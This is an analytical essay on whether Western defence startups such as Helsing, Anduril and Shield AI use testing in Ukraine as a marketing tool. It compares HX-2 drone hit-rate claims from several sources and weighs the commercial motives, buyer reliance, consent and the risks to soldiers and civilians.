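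A spokesperson also called Bloomberg's main source, a presentation, "unapproved and unverified" in The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*. "Unapproved" is correct, since the German ministry confirmed that its management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. But its contents could still be accurate, and people in Germany and Ukraine separately described the jamming and the catapult faults to Bloomberg.

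Helsing and Bloomberg may both be right about the orders. A Ukrainian unit can ask for 1,000 drones while Kyiv holds off on ordering them. Bloomberg reported that Germany would not pay for another batch until Ukraine showed interest. The Defense Post described the requests as "orders for more than 1,000 units", a much stronger claim than Helsing made in its own statement.

If the request for 1,000 drones is genuine, it is the strongest evidence in Helsing's favour, because soldiers have little reason to ask for a weapon they think is useless. However, the drones cost them nothing, and they may have expected Helsing to fix the faults. The "encouraging" hit rate is weaker evidence because Helsing gave no number, and a hit rate for flights excludes drones that failed to take off. Helsing also didn't address the missing AI functions or the lost links in its public statement.

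### The HX-2 at the front in 2026

The first sign of wider use came from a Russian Telegram channel for drone developers. In February 2026 it published footage of HX-2 wreckage and reported strikes on repair crews some way behind the front, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Complaining About German HX-2 Drone Strikes* (2026). The channel had no reason to promote Helsing, so its report is good evidence that Ukraine was using the drone in combat, though wreckage is weak evidence of how often it hit its targets.

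In March, DW's reporter joined Black's crew near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. The crew had chosen a day with a good forecast and planned to fly several dozen kilometres into Russian-held territory. The motor didn't start on the first attempt because the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station. The second attempt worked, but then clouds came in, the pilot had difficulty navigating and the crew aborted the mission. DW doesn't explain the difficulty, but clouds probably hamper map matching, as fog does.

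On the crew's next mission, after the reporter had left, the HX-2 hit a truck. The soldiers showed DW a reconnaissance drone's video of the strike and attributed the hit to better weather. Black said the HX-2 was harder to shoot down than the HF-1 but, like most drones, was vulnerable to electronic warfare. The crew had found other shortcomings but did not want to make them public.

Oleksandr Karpyuk, the unit's senior sergeant, said he wanted to keep working with the HX-2. He told DW that the HF-1 had also done badly at first, but that Helsing had responded to feedback and the older drone had since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. He didn't give the earlier hit rate, and it isn't clear whether the 50% figure includes drones that never reached the target area.

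Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not yet flown at the front "in sufficient numbers" for a fundamental assessment. It didn't answer when DW asked in late April for the current hit rate.

Soldiers of the 59th Brigade gave a much higher figure in a film by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet. They said about 80% of the HX-2s they launched hit their targets, according to *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*, DraftIDF's undated account of the film. In one case, the crew destroyed a rocket launcher parked far behind its firing position. The soldiers mentioned some manufacturing defects in propellers and launch mechanisms, praised Helsing's round-the-clock support and asked for a bigger warhead.

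They blamed the other 20% on faulty catapult launches and extreme signal loss. That would mean Russian troops shot down none of the drones and none simply missed, so the 80% looks like an estimate by people who were happy with the weapon rather than a careful count. A state outlet also has a reason to show donated German drones doing well.

Rozouvan's *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (2026) cites an unnamed defence industry source who said in October that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in the past year. The source spoke of "our end-users", so they probably work for Helsing or one of its partners. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026), a Ukrainian report, attributes the same claim to sources in Ukraine's defence establishment, which makes the claim sound more independent than it is. The report also cites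 analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, who cautioned that the claim is hard to verify independently.

"Thousands" of missions is possible. At 300 drones a month, Helsing would have delivered 2,700 between January and September 2026. But a strike drone normally flies only once, so Ukrainian units would have had to use most of those. And if Helsing was right in the spring that too few had flown to judge the drone, most of the missions must have taken place since then. For comparison, Ukraine launched more than 10,000 American-made Hornet strike drones in the summer of 2026.

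One reason for the growing demand, according to the source, is that the HX-2 uses its own radio link instead of Starlink, so it can hit targets near Donetsk where Russian jamming of Starlink keeps other drones away. If so, units may want the HX-2 for its radio at least as much as for its AI.

### Trials away from the front

Helsing says the HX-2 hit nearly 100% of its targets in tests with the German and British militaries in October 2025.

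In May 2026, American soldiers tried the HX-2 during Project Flytrap, an exercise in Lithuania. *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites an Axios report of 15 successful engagements and two near-misses from 17 drones. A Helsing representative called the drones "Ukraine-proven" and said they had "struck target after target". Helsing's engineers were present at the exercise, and frontline crews can't count on having that support.

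Helsing then reported a "100% strike rate" from three weeks of tests with the Portuguese army in September and October, part of a European Defence Agency programme. A representative told Rozouvan that some targets were moving and that jamming blocked satellite navigation all the way to the target. Such jamming properly tests the HX-2's map matching. But the people who spoke to Bloomberg had complained about the link to the operator, and the representative's account doesn't mention jamming of that link or the number of drones flown.

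The German army held its own live-fire tests at Meppen, in north-west Germany, in the week of 9 November 2026. The HX-2 and Stark's Virtus both had to hit set targets reliably and detonate their warheads properly. The procurement office announced that both had passed but didn't publish the number of shots or the success rates, as Höller reports in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026). The tests covered mainly the approach and attack, so they would have revealed little about catapult launches or links that fail on the way to the target.

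The German pass is also provisional. Wiegold explains in *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr* (2026) that neither drone is fully developed and that the German ministry deliberately chose to buy, test and train simultaneously to save time. According to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), firm orders so far cover only the drones needed for qualification because parliament allows series purchases only once a drone has qualified.

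### Which figures can be compared

| Date | Result | Source | Counted out of | Source's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | HX-2: nearly 100% hit | Helsing, in Espreso | Unpublished number, German and British tests | Seller |
| Presentation of November 2025 | HX-2: 25% launched | German ministry presentation, in Espreso | Drones in frontline tests, number unknown | Germany pays for the drones |
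| Reported January 2026 | HX-2: 36% hit | Ukrainian document, in Militarnyi | 14 "cases", presumably flights | User, wants faults fixed |
| Reported January 2026 | Model not named: about 40% hits or near-hits | Die Welt, in IMI | One unit's missions | User, wants faults fixed |
| Reported July 2026 | HF-1: over 50% hit | Sergeant Karpyuk, in DW | Targets near Pokrovsk, basis unclear | User, wants to keep Helsing's drones |
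| May 2026 | HX-2: 88% hit | Axios, in Litnarovych | 17 drones in a US exercise | Helsing sells, US Army may buy |
| Undated | HX-2: about 80% hit | Soldiers in a state film, in DraftIDF | Drones "launched", apparently including failed launches | Users of donated drones, state publicity |
| September–October 2026 | HX-2: 100% hit | Helsing, in Rozouvan | Unpublished number, Portuguese trial | Seller |
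| November 2026 | HX-2: passed, no rate given | German procurement office, in Höller | Unpublished number of shots | Buyer that wants the drone soon |

The range results show no trend. Helsing was reporting results of nearly 100% in the autumn of 2025, around the time that three quarters of the drones in the Ukrainian test failed to launch. Since that version scored almost perfectly on the range, the 100% from Portugal is little evidence that Helsing has since fixed it. The result from Lithuania, 15 out of 17, is more informative because it gives the total and includes two failures, but it still comes from an exercise.

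The most useful combat figures to compare are the 25% launch rate in the earlier test and the 80% hit rate claimed by the soldiers in the film. The soldiers counted faulty catapult launches as failures, so their hit rate seems to cover every drone placed on the catapult. If so, at least 80% of their drones took off. Even if the soldiers exaggerated and the true hit rate was 50%, the launch rate had at least doubled. The units and conditions differed, but a change that large probably reflects a real improvement in the drone, the catapult or the crews' training.

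The improvement in hits is less certain. A rise from 36% to 80% is too large to be chance if both numbers are right, but the first is based on only 14 cases and the second is an estimate from a promotional film. Karpyuk's 50% figure can't confirm the improvement because it is for the HF-1, a different aircraft, though it does suggest that Helsing can improve a drone after a bad start.

No one has published a hit rate for HX-2s under heavy jamming of the control link, the problem Helsing said its AI would solve. Black still considered the drone vulnerable to electronic warfare in March, and the soldiers in the film still listed signal loss as one of the two reasons their attacks failed.

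## Do commercial motives drive the testing, and does it matter?

There is strong evidence that Western defense startups go to Ukraine to help them sell elsewhere, but this doesn't settle whether they mislead buyers or wrong Ukraine. A company that goes mainly to win a Pentagon contract can still describe its record there honestly and give soldiers a drone they want. Good intentions also don't guarantee that a company will be honest with later customers.

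### Who pays in Ukraine, and who profits later

James Acuna, the drone consultant, told the Kyiv Independent that American drone makers "ain't trying out for the Ukrainian team" and want contracts from the US Department of Defense. The way companies entered the war supports his view. Shield AI donated its first V-BATs, and Mathews writes that it and many other American startups made such donations to prove that their drones could hold up in a conflict zone. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, gave Ukraine its software for free. Bergengruen (2024) concluded in the TIME cover story *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* that short-term profit had little to do with it. In January 2024, Israel's Defence Ministry signed a deal with Palantir for help with its own war.

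Foreign governments paid for most of the larger deliveries. For Anduril at least, the known sums are small compared with its other business. The £30 million (about $40 million) contract for Altius drones equals less than 2% of the company's 2025 revenue. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) puts that revenue at $2.2 billion.

Acuna was speaking in late 2024, and his description fits Shield AI less well now. The company began selling V-BATs to Ukraine in 2025, and that August the Ukrainian Defence Ministry cleared it to compete for state contracts. His description fits Helsing worst, because the war brought Helsing sales as well as publicity: it had orders for thousands of drones for Ukraine, paid for by Germany.

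Helsing says it makes no profit on Ukrainian deliveries, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment*. Outsiders can't check this, since Germany keeps the price secret. Even if it's true, a sale at cost pays for workers and machines. Helsing's factory was already making 450 HX-2s a month in the summer of 2025, well before the German parliament approved money for any of them.

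Investors have done very well. Anduril's valuation rose from $30.5 billion in November 2025 to $61 billion in May 2026 and about $90 billion in October. Shield AI's rose from $5.6 billion to $12.7 billion in March 2026 (Shield AI, 2026), and Helsing's reached $18 billion in July (Dina, *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*, 2026). But the timing makes it hard to attribute these gains to performance in Ukraine. Anduril's valuation roughly tripled in the year after Reuters and The Wall Street Journal reported its drones' failures there, and Shield AI's more than doubled soon after the company paused flights because of crashes.

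Investors are probably betting on larger military budgets. Shield AI's Brandon Tseng told Mathews (2026) that global conflicts were making governments and investors see the need for modern forces. Anduril's $90 billion valuation is about 41 times its 2025 revenue. Its newest deals include a US Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion, which has no obvious link to Ukraine. The "battle-tested" label may have helped these companies raise money early on, but it can't explain much of the recent increase.

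Lobbying also rose during the war. Anduril reported spending $210,000 on federal lobbying in the last quarter of 2021 and $490,000 in the third quarter of 2024, while Skydio's spending rose from $100,000 a quarter to $170,000. The companies spend more than this to influence the federal government, because US law defines lobbying narrowly. Still, any growing defence company would probably lobby more, even without the war.

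In 2022, William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, an anti-war think tank, warned more broadly of a push to "exploit the war in Ukraine to jack up Pentagon spending" on things that have nothing to do with defending the country. His objection would apply even if every American drone worked perfectly. Anduril's August 2024 fundraising announcement is a good example of what worried him. In it, the company used Ukraine to argue that the United States would run out of weapons within weeks in a major conflict. The argument serves Anduril's interests, but it may also be correct, since an army can reasonably conclude from a war that consumes thousands of drones a day that its own stocks are too small.

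### What the buyers relied on

The label seems to help get products noticed, though it is less clear whether it leads to sales. Deborah Fairlamb, whose fund invests in Ukrainian startups, told Bergengruen that at one European defence conference "no one would even look at a product" without a "Tested in Ukraine" stamp.

In November 2025 the Pentagon announced a purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million, on the same day as the US Air Force demonstration of the drone in Florida, according to Reuters. Officials must have agreed the purchase before they could know how the demonstration went, so the timing means little, even if it looks bad. The money was part of a contract for "testing, training and supportability", and the American military can fly the drone itself, so it doesn't have to trust Anduril's account of how the drone performed in Ukraine.

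Taiwan's case is harder to judge. Its army received 131 Anduril drones in 2025, and Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, delivered the first Altius drones there that August. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had given up on the Altius the year before, but Taiwan may have ordered it before then. Bergengruen reported in early 2024 that Taiwan was using Ukraine as a blueprint for its drone programme, but that doesn't explain why it chose the Altius in particular.

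When Poland's navy ordered V-BAT drones in June 2026, Shield AI co-founder Ryan Tseng said the aircraft had "proven its capabilities in Ukraine and beyond". The Polish procurement agency's statement, as quoted in *Poland buys V-BAT drones to boost Baltic Sea naval operations* (Adamowski, 2026), covered only what it was buying and when. Poland had other reasons to choose the V-BAT, which takes off from a ship without a runway and already flies with the US and Japanese navies. Shield AI had also just offered Poland a part in building its planned X-BAT fighter jet.

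The German army's purchase is the most revealing, because the worst Ukrainian figures were public before parliament voted. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that only a quarter of HX-2s had launched in a frontline test. A month later, the budget committee approved about €540 million for strike drones. Helsing and its competitor Stark each got about €269 million, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026). The previous December, Germany's top general, Carsten Breuer, had rejected claims of poor performance and pointed to hit rates above 90% in recent tests, as Kohanets and Frolova report in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*.

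Stark won its contract even though its Virtus drone had failed four times in British and German trials the previous autumn, according to The Jerusalem Post. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms maker, at first missed out because it couldn't present a working demonstrator, DroneXL reported. Parliament approved Rheinmetall's drone in April, according to Janes. The government does not seem to have chosen drones simply by their record in Ukraine.

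The war did persuade Germany that it needed this type of weapon. Defence minister Boris Pistorius said the army was drawing on Ukrainian experience, in which strike drones had become crucial. Prus writes in *German parliament approves €540 million loitering munition systems procurement* that both models were adapted to German requirements after testing in Ukraine. Parliament was still cautious and capped spending at €1 billion per supplier. The ministry's original plan would have allowed up to €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark.

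Senior Pentagon officials were sceptical too. Bill LaPlante, who ran weapons buying under President Biden, said in November 2023 that "the tech bros aren't helping us too much" in Ukraine and predicted that they would try to take credit anyway. According to Albergotti, Stephen Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, wondered aloud in 2025 whether Anduril made only "toys".

So there is little sign that the claims fooled these governments. Legislators and taxpayers are easier to mislead, as are smaller countries that can't test a drone under heavy jamming. The clearest problem is Luckey's boast about the value of the Russian targets that Altius drones had destroyed. Even if his total is right, a prospective buyer would also want to know that the SBU had stopped using the drone.

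### The "war lab" criticism

Ukrainian officials themselves promoted the idea of a war laboratory. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told Bergengruen that "our big mission is to make Ukraine the world's tech R&D lab". Critics worry about who will control what the laboratory produces.

*Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) argues that venture-backed firms treat wars as testing grounds and marketing opportunities. It adds that a company's interests may diverge from those of the state it serves when the company's market value depends on how well it seems to perform in a war. The paper also cites Elke Schwarz and Mark Howard, who argue that growth drives such firms more than public accountability or ethical restraint does. Rita Konaev of Georgetown University told Bergengruen that most companies in Ukraine say they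 share American security goals, but asked what happens when they don't.

These arguments apply better to Palantir than to a drone maker. An army that plans its operations on a company's software can't easily switch in the middle of a war, and the company may know things about the system that the army doesn't. Ukraine has responded by building its own battlefield software, Delta. A strike drone creates much less dependence, and the SBU could simply stop using the Altius. But a drone that needs its maker's updates to keep up with Russian jamming can become useless if the company loses interest and stops providing them.

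Control of battlefield data matters to the drone makers as well, since they can use the data to train target recognition. Ukraine has kept fairly strong control, since companies see only data selected for their needs, according to an article from the think tank CEPA. Fedorov, by then defence minister, described an exchange in which partners train their models and Ukraine gets autonomous systems sooner. But a company that loses access to the images still has the model it trained on them. Unless Ukraine also negotiates a share of later sales or a right to use the model, it could end up paying for improvements that its own data made possible.

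Another objection is that weapons developed in Ukraine will spread. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls the war the clearest case of a smaller conflict serving as a laboratory for AI warfare, and argues that the results reach other states and armed groups and speed up arms races between great powers. This is plausible, but Western startups deserve only a small part of the blame, because the spread would continue without them. Ukrainian companies make most of Ukraine's drones, and Russia is developing its own.

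### Does Ukraine's consent settle the matter?

Ukraine invited the companies. Its ministers advertised the front as a testing ground at trade conferences, and its government now runs an official testing scheme for foreign firms. Outside critics who call this exploitation have to explain why Ukraine's elected government misjudged its own interests.

Desperation doesn't make Ukraine's consent to the testing worthless. The best objection is that a country fighting for survival will agree to almost anything. Alex Bornyakov, Fedorov's deputy, said of the first months that "there was no process. There was chaos", and officials took whatever help companies offered. But a dying patient can validly agree to try an experimental drug, and the doctors offering it aren't to blame for the illness. The doctors must tell the patient honestly what they know about the drug, and the patient must be free to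 stop.

Ukraine passes the second of those tests, the freedom to stop, more easily every year. By late 2023 Kyiv had become choosier about which companies could refine products at the front. A senior Palantir executive told Bergengruen that the message from officials seemed to have become "you're lucky to be here". Ukraine also spends little of its own money on American drones, which limits its financial losses when one performs poorly.

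Whether the companies were honest is a harder question. Anduril seems to have misunderstood Russian jamming in 2022, which was a mistake rather than a deception. Helsing's HX-2 drones reached Ukraine's 14th Regiment without at least some of the advertised AI functions, and nobody has published what the crews knew. If Helsing told the regiment what was missing, this was a fair trial of an unfinished product, but otherwise the regiment agreed to test something other than what it received.

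A government can also consent only for the state. Soldiers fly what their commanders give them, although units in this war have unusual freedom to request equipment. Civilians have no such choice, but they have an enormous stake in Ukraine's defence, so a rule forbidding untested weapons until every risk was known could easily harm them more than protect them.

### Soldiers, civilians and the money

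A faulty drone puts its crew at risk even if it doesn't explode in the wrong place. Soldiers have to bring it near the front, set it up and often try again when it fails, all within reach of Russian weapons. Reuters reported that Ukrainian troops were frustrated and did not report any deaths, but such casualties would be hard to trace to a drone.

Testing can also endanger people more directly. During a 2024 test of Shield AI's V-BAT in the United States, a Navy service member grabbed the propeller of a drone that had tipped over and lost the tips of three fingers. The Navy's investigation found that the company's preflight briefing lacked sufficient emergency instructions, according to Mathews. Shield AI added hands-on training and later a launch and landing system that doesn't require anyone to be near the drone.

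How much risk is acceptable depends on what the soldiers would otherwise use. The special operators who tried the V-BAT near Dnipro in 2024 had already lost their other reconnaissance drones to jamming, so an unproven aircraft was worth trying. A crew that gives up a reliable Ukrainian drone to test a foreign one has much more to lose.

Company staff take some of the risk too. In April 2025 two Russian Shahed drones destroyed a hangar in Kyiv where 30 Shield AI employees had been working two weeks earlier. James Lythgoe, who runs the company's Ukrainian operations, had moved them because he worried about the attention the V-BAT was attracting. The number of staff is modest evidence that Shield AI wanted more than a slogan, which wouldn't require 30 people in Kyiv.

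The risk to civilians is harder to assess. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Ukraine's battle-tested tech* (2024), from a Canadian disarmament group, points out that outsiders don't know how Ukraine handles the risk from new AI weapons or whether anyone holds foreign companies accountable. A pilot approves each HX-2 target, which helps but can't prevent every mistake. The article's better point is that tools useful in Ukraine might kill many civilians if a later buyer uses them against irregular fighters in a crowded city. Buyers can't judge that risk from the label "battle-tested", because a drone that reliably finds trucks behind a front line may not be able to tell a fighter from a bystander.

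In mid-2024, according to The Ploughshares Monitor, only 58 of about 200 Ukrainian drone companies had government contracts, and Ukraine couldn't afford to support the industry alone. Denmark had contributed $28.5 million to Ukrainian drone makers and Canada $2.1 million. The British-led fund later ordered about $40 million worth of Altius drones, more than both contributions combined.

Cheap drones can't do every job, and Ukraine's navy reportedly liked the Altius. Donor governments might not have offered the same money to Ukrainian factories, since they like to support their own industries, but Denmark's contribution shows that this is a choice. Where the money would have bought more in Ukraine, the governments that spent it deserve most of the criticism. Companies deserve less, and almost none for drones they gave away, although even those take up crews' time.

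### When a selfish motive matters

Bryan Sardoch of Bavovna.AI thinks a company's motive for testing in Ukraine matters morally. He told the Kyiv Independent that testing there to give Ukraine better products is "great", but that using the country "as a tagline" to sell to South Korea is a problem. He also accused some companies of making money from the US government without supporting the soldiers who used their drones. Sardoch's company competes for some of the same money, but he knew the problem well from spending the early part of the war fixing American and British drones for Ukrainian troops.

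His line is hard to apply because most companies want both. If a V-BAT finds an air-defence launcher, the soldier using it is no worse off because Shield AI hoped to impress the Polish navy. Commercial ambition can help, since a firm that expects large sales elsewhere can afford to keep engineers in Ukraine. Anduril says it has had a nearly continuous presence there, funded from its own research budget, with engineers working beside the units, according to Chomsky. Feedback from Ukraine led to the Ghost X and the reworked V-BAT. A selfish motive alone doesn't wrong anyone if the weapon works, its maker describes it honestly and soldiers are free to reject it.

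Motive still helps predict what a company will do when helping Ukraine conflicts with selling elsewhere. A firm whose real customer is the Pentagon has little reason to keep fixing a drone for Ukraine once it has a combat video and a letter of thanks. Acuna says Anduril did roughly this when the Ghost X had problems, while Anduril says its engineers never stopped working. Sardoch's complaint about support is therefore more useful than his test of intent, because support leaves evidence. An investigator could count the updates a company shipped after first announcing success, or ask units how long the company took to answer them.

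Ukraine can't discipline a firm that came for the reputation by withholding orders, because it was never going to place many. It does control that reputation, and a public statement from the government that a drone had failed could hurt its maker far more than losing a Ukrainian order. But Ukraine's own secrecy rules mostly prevent the government from making such statements.
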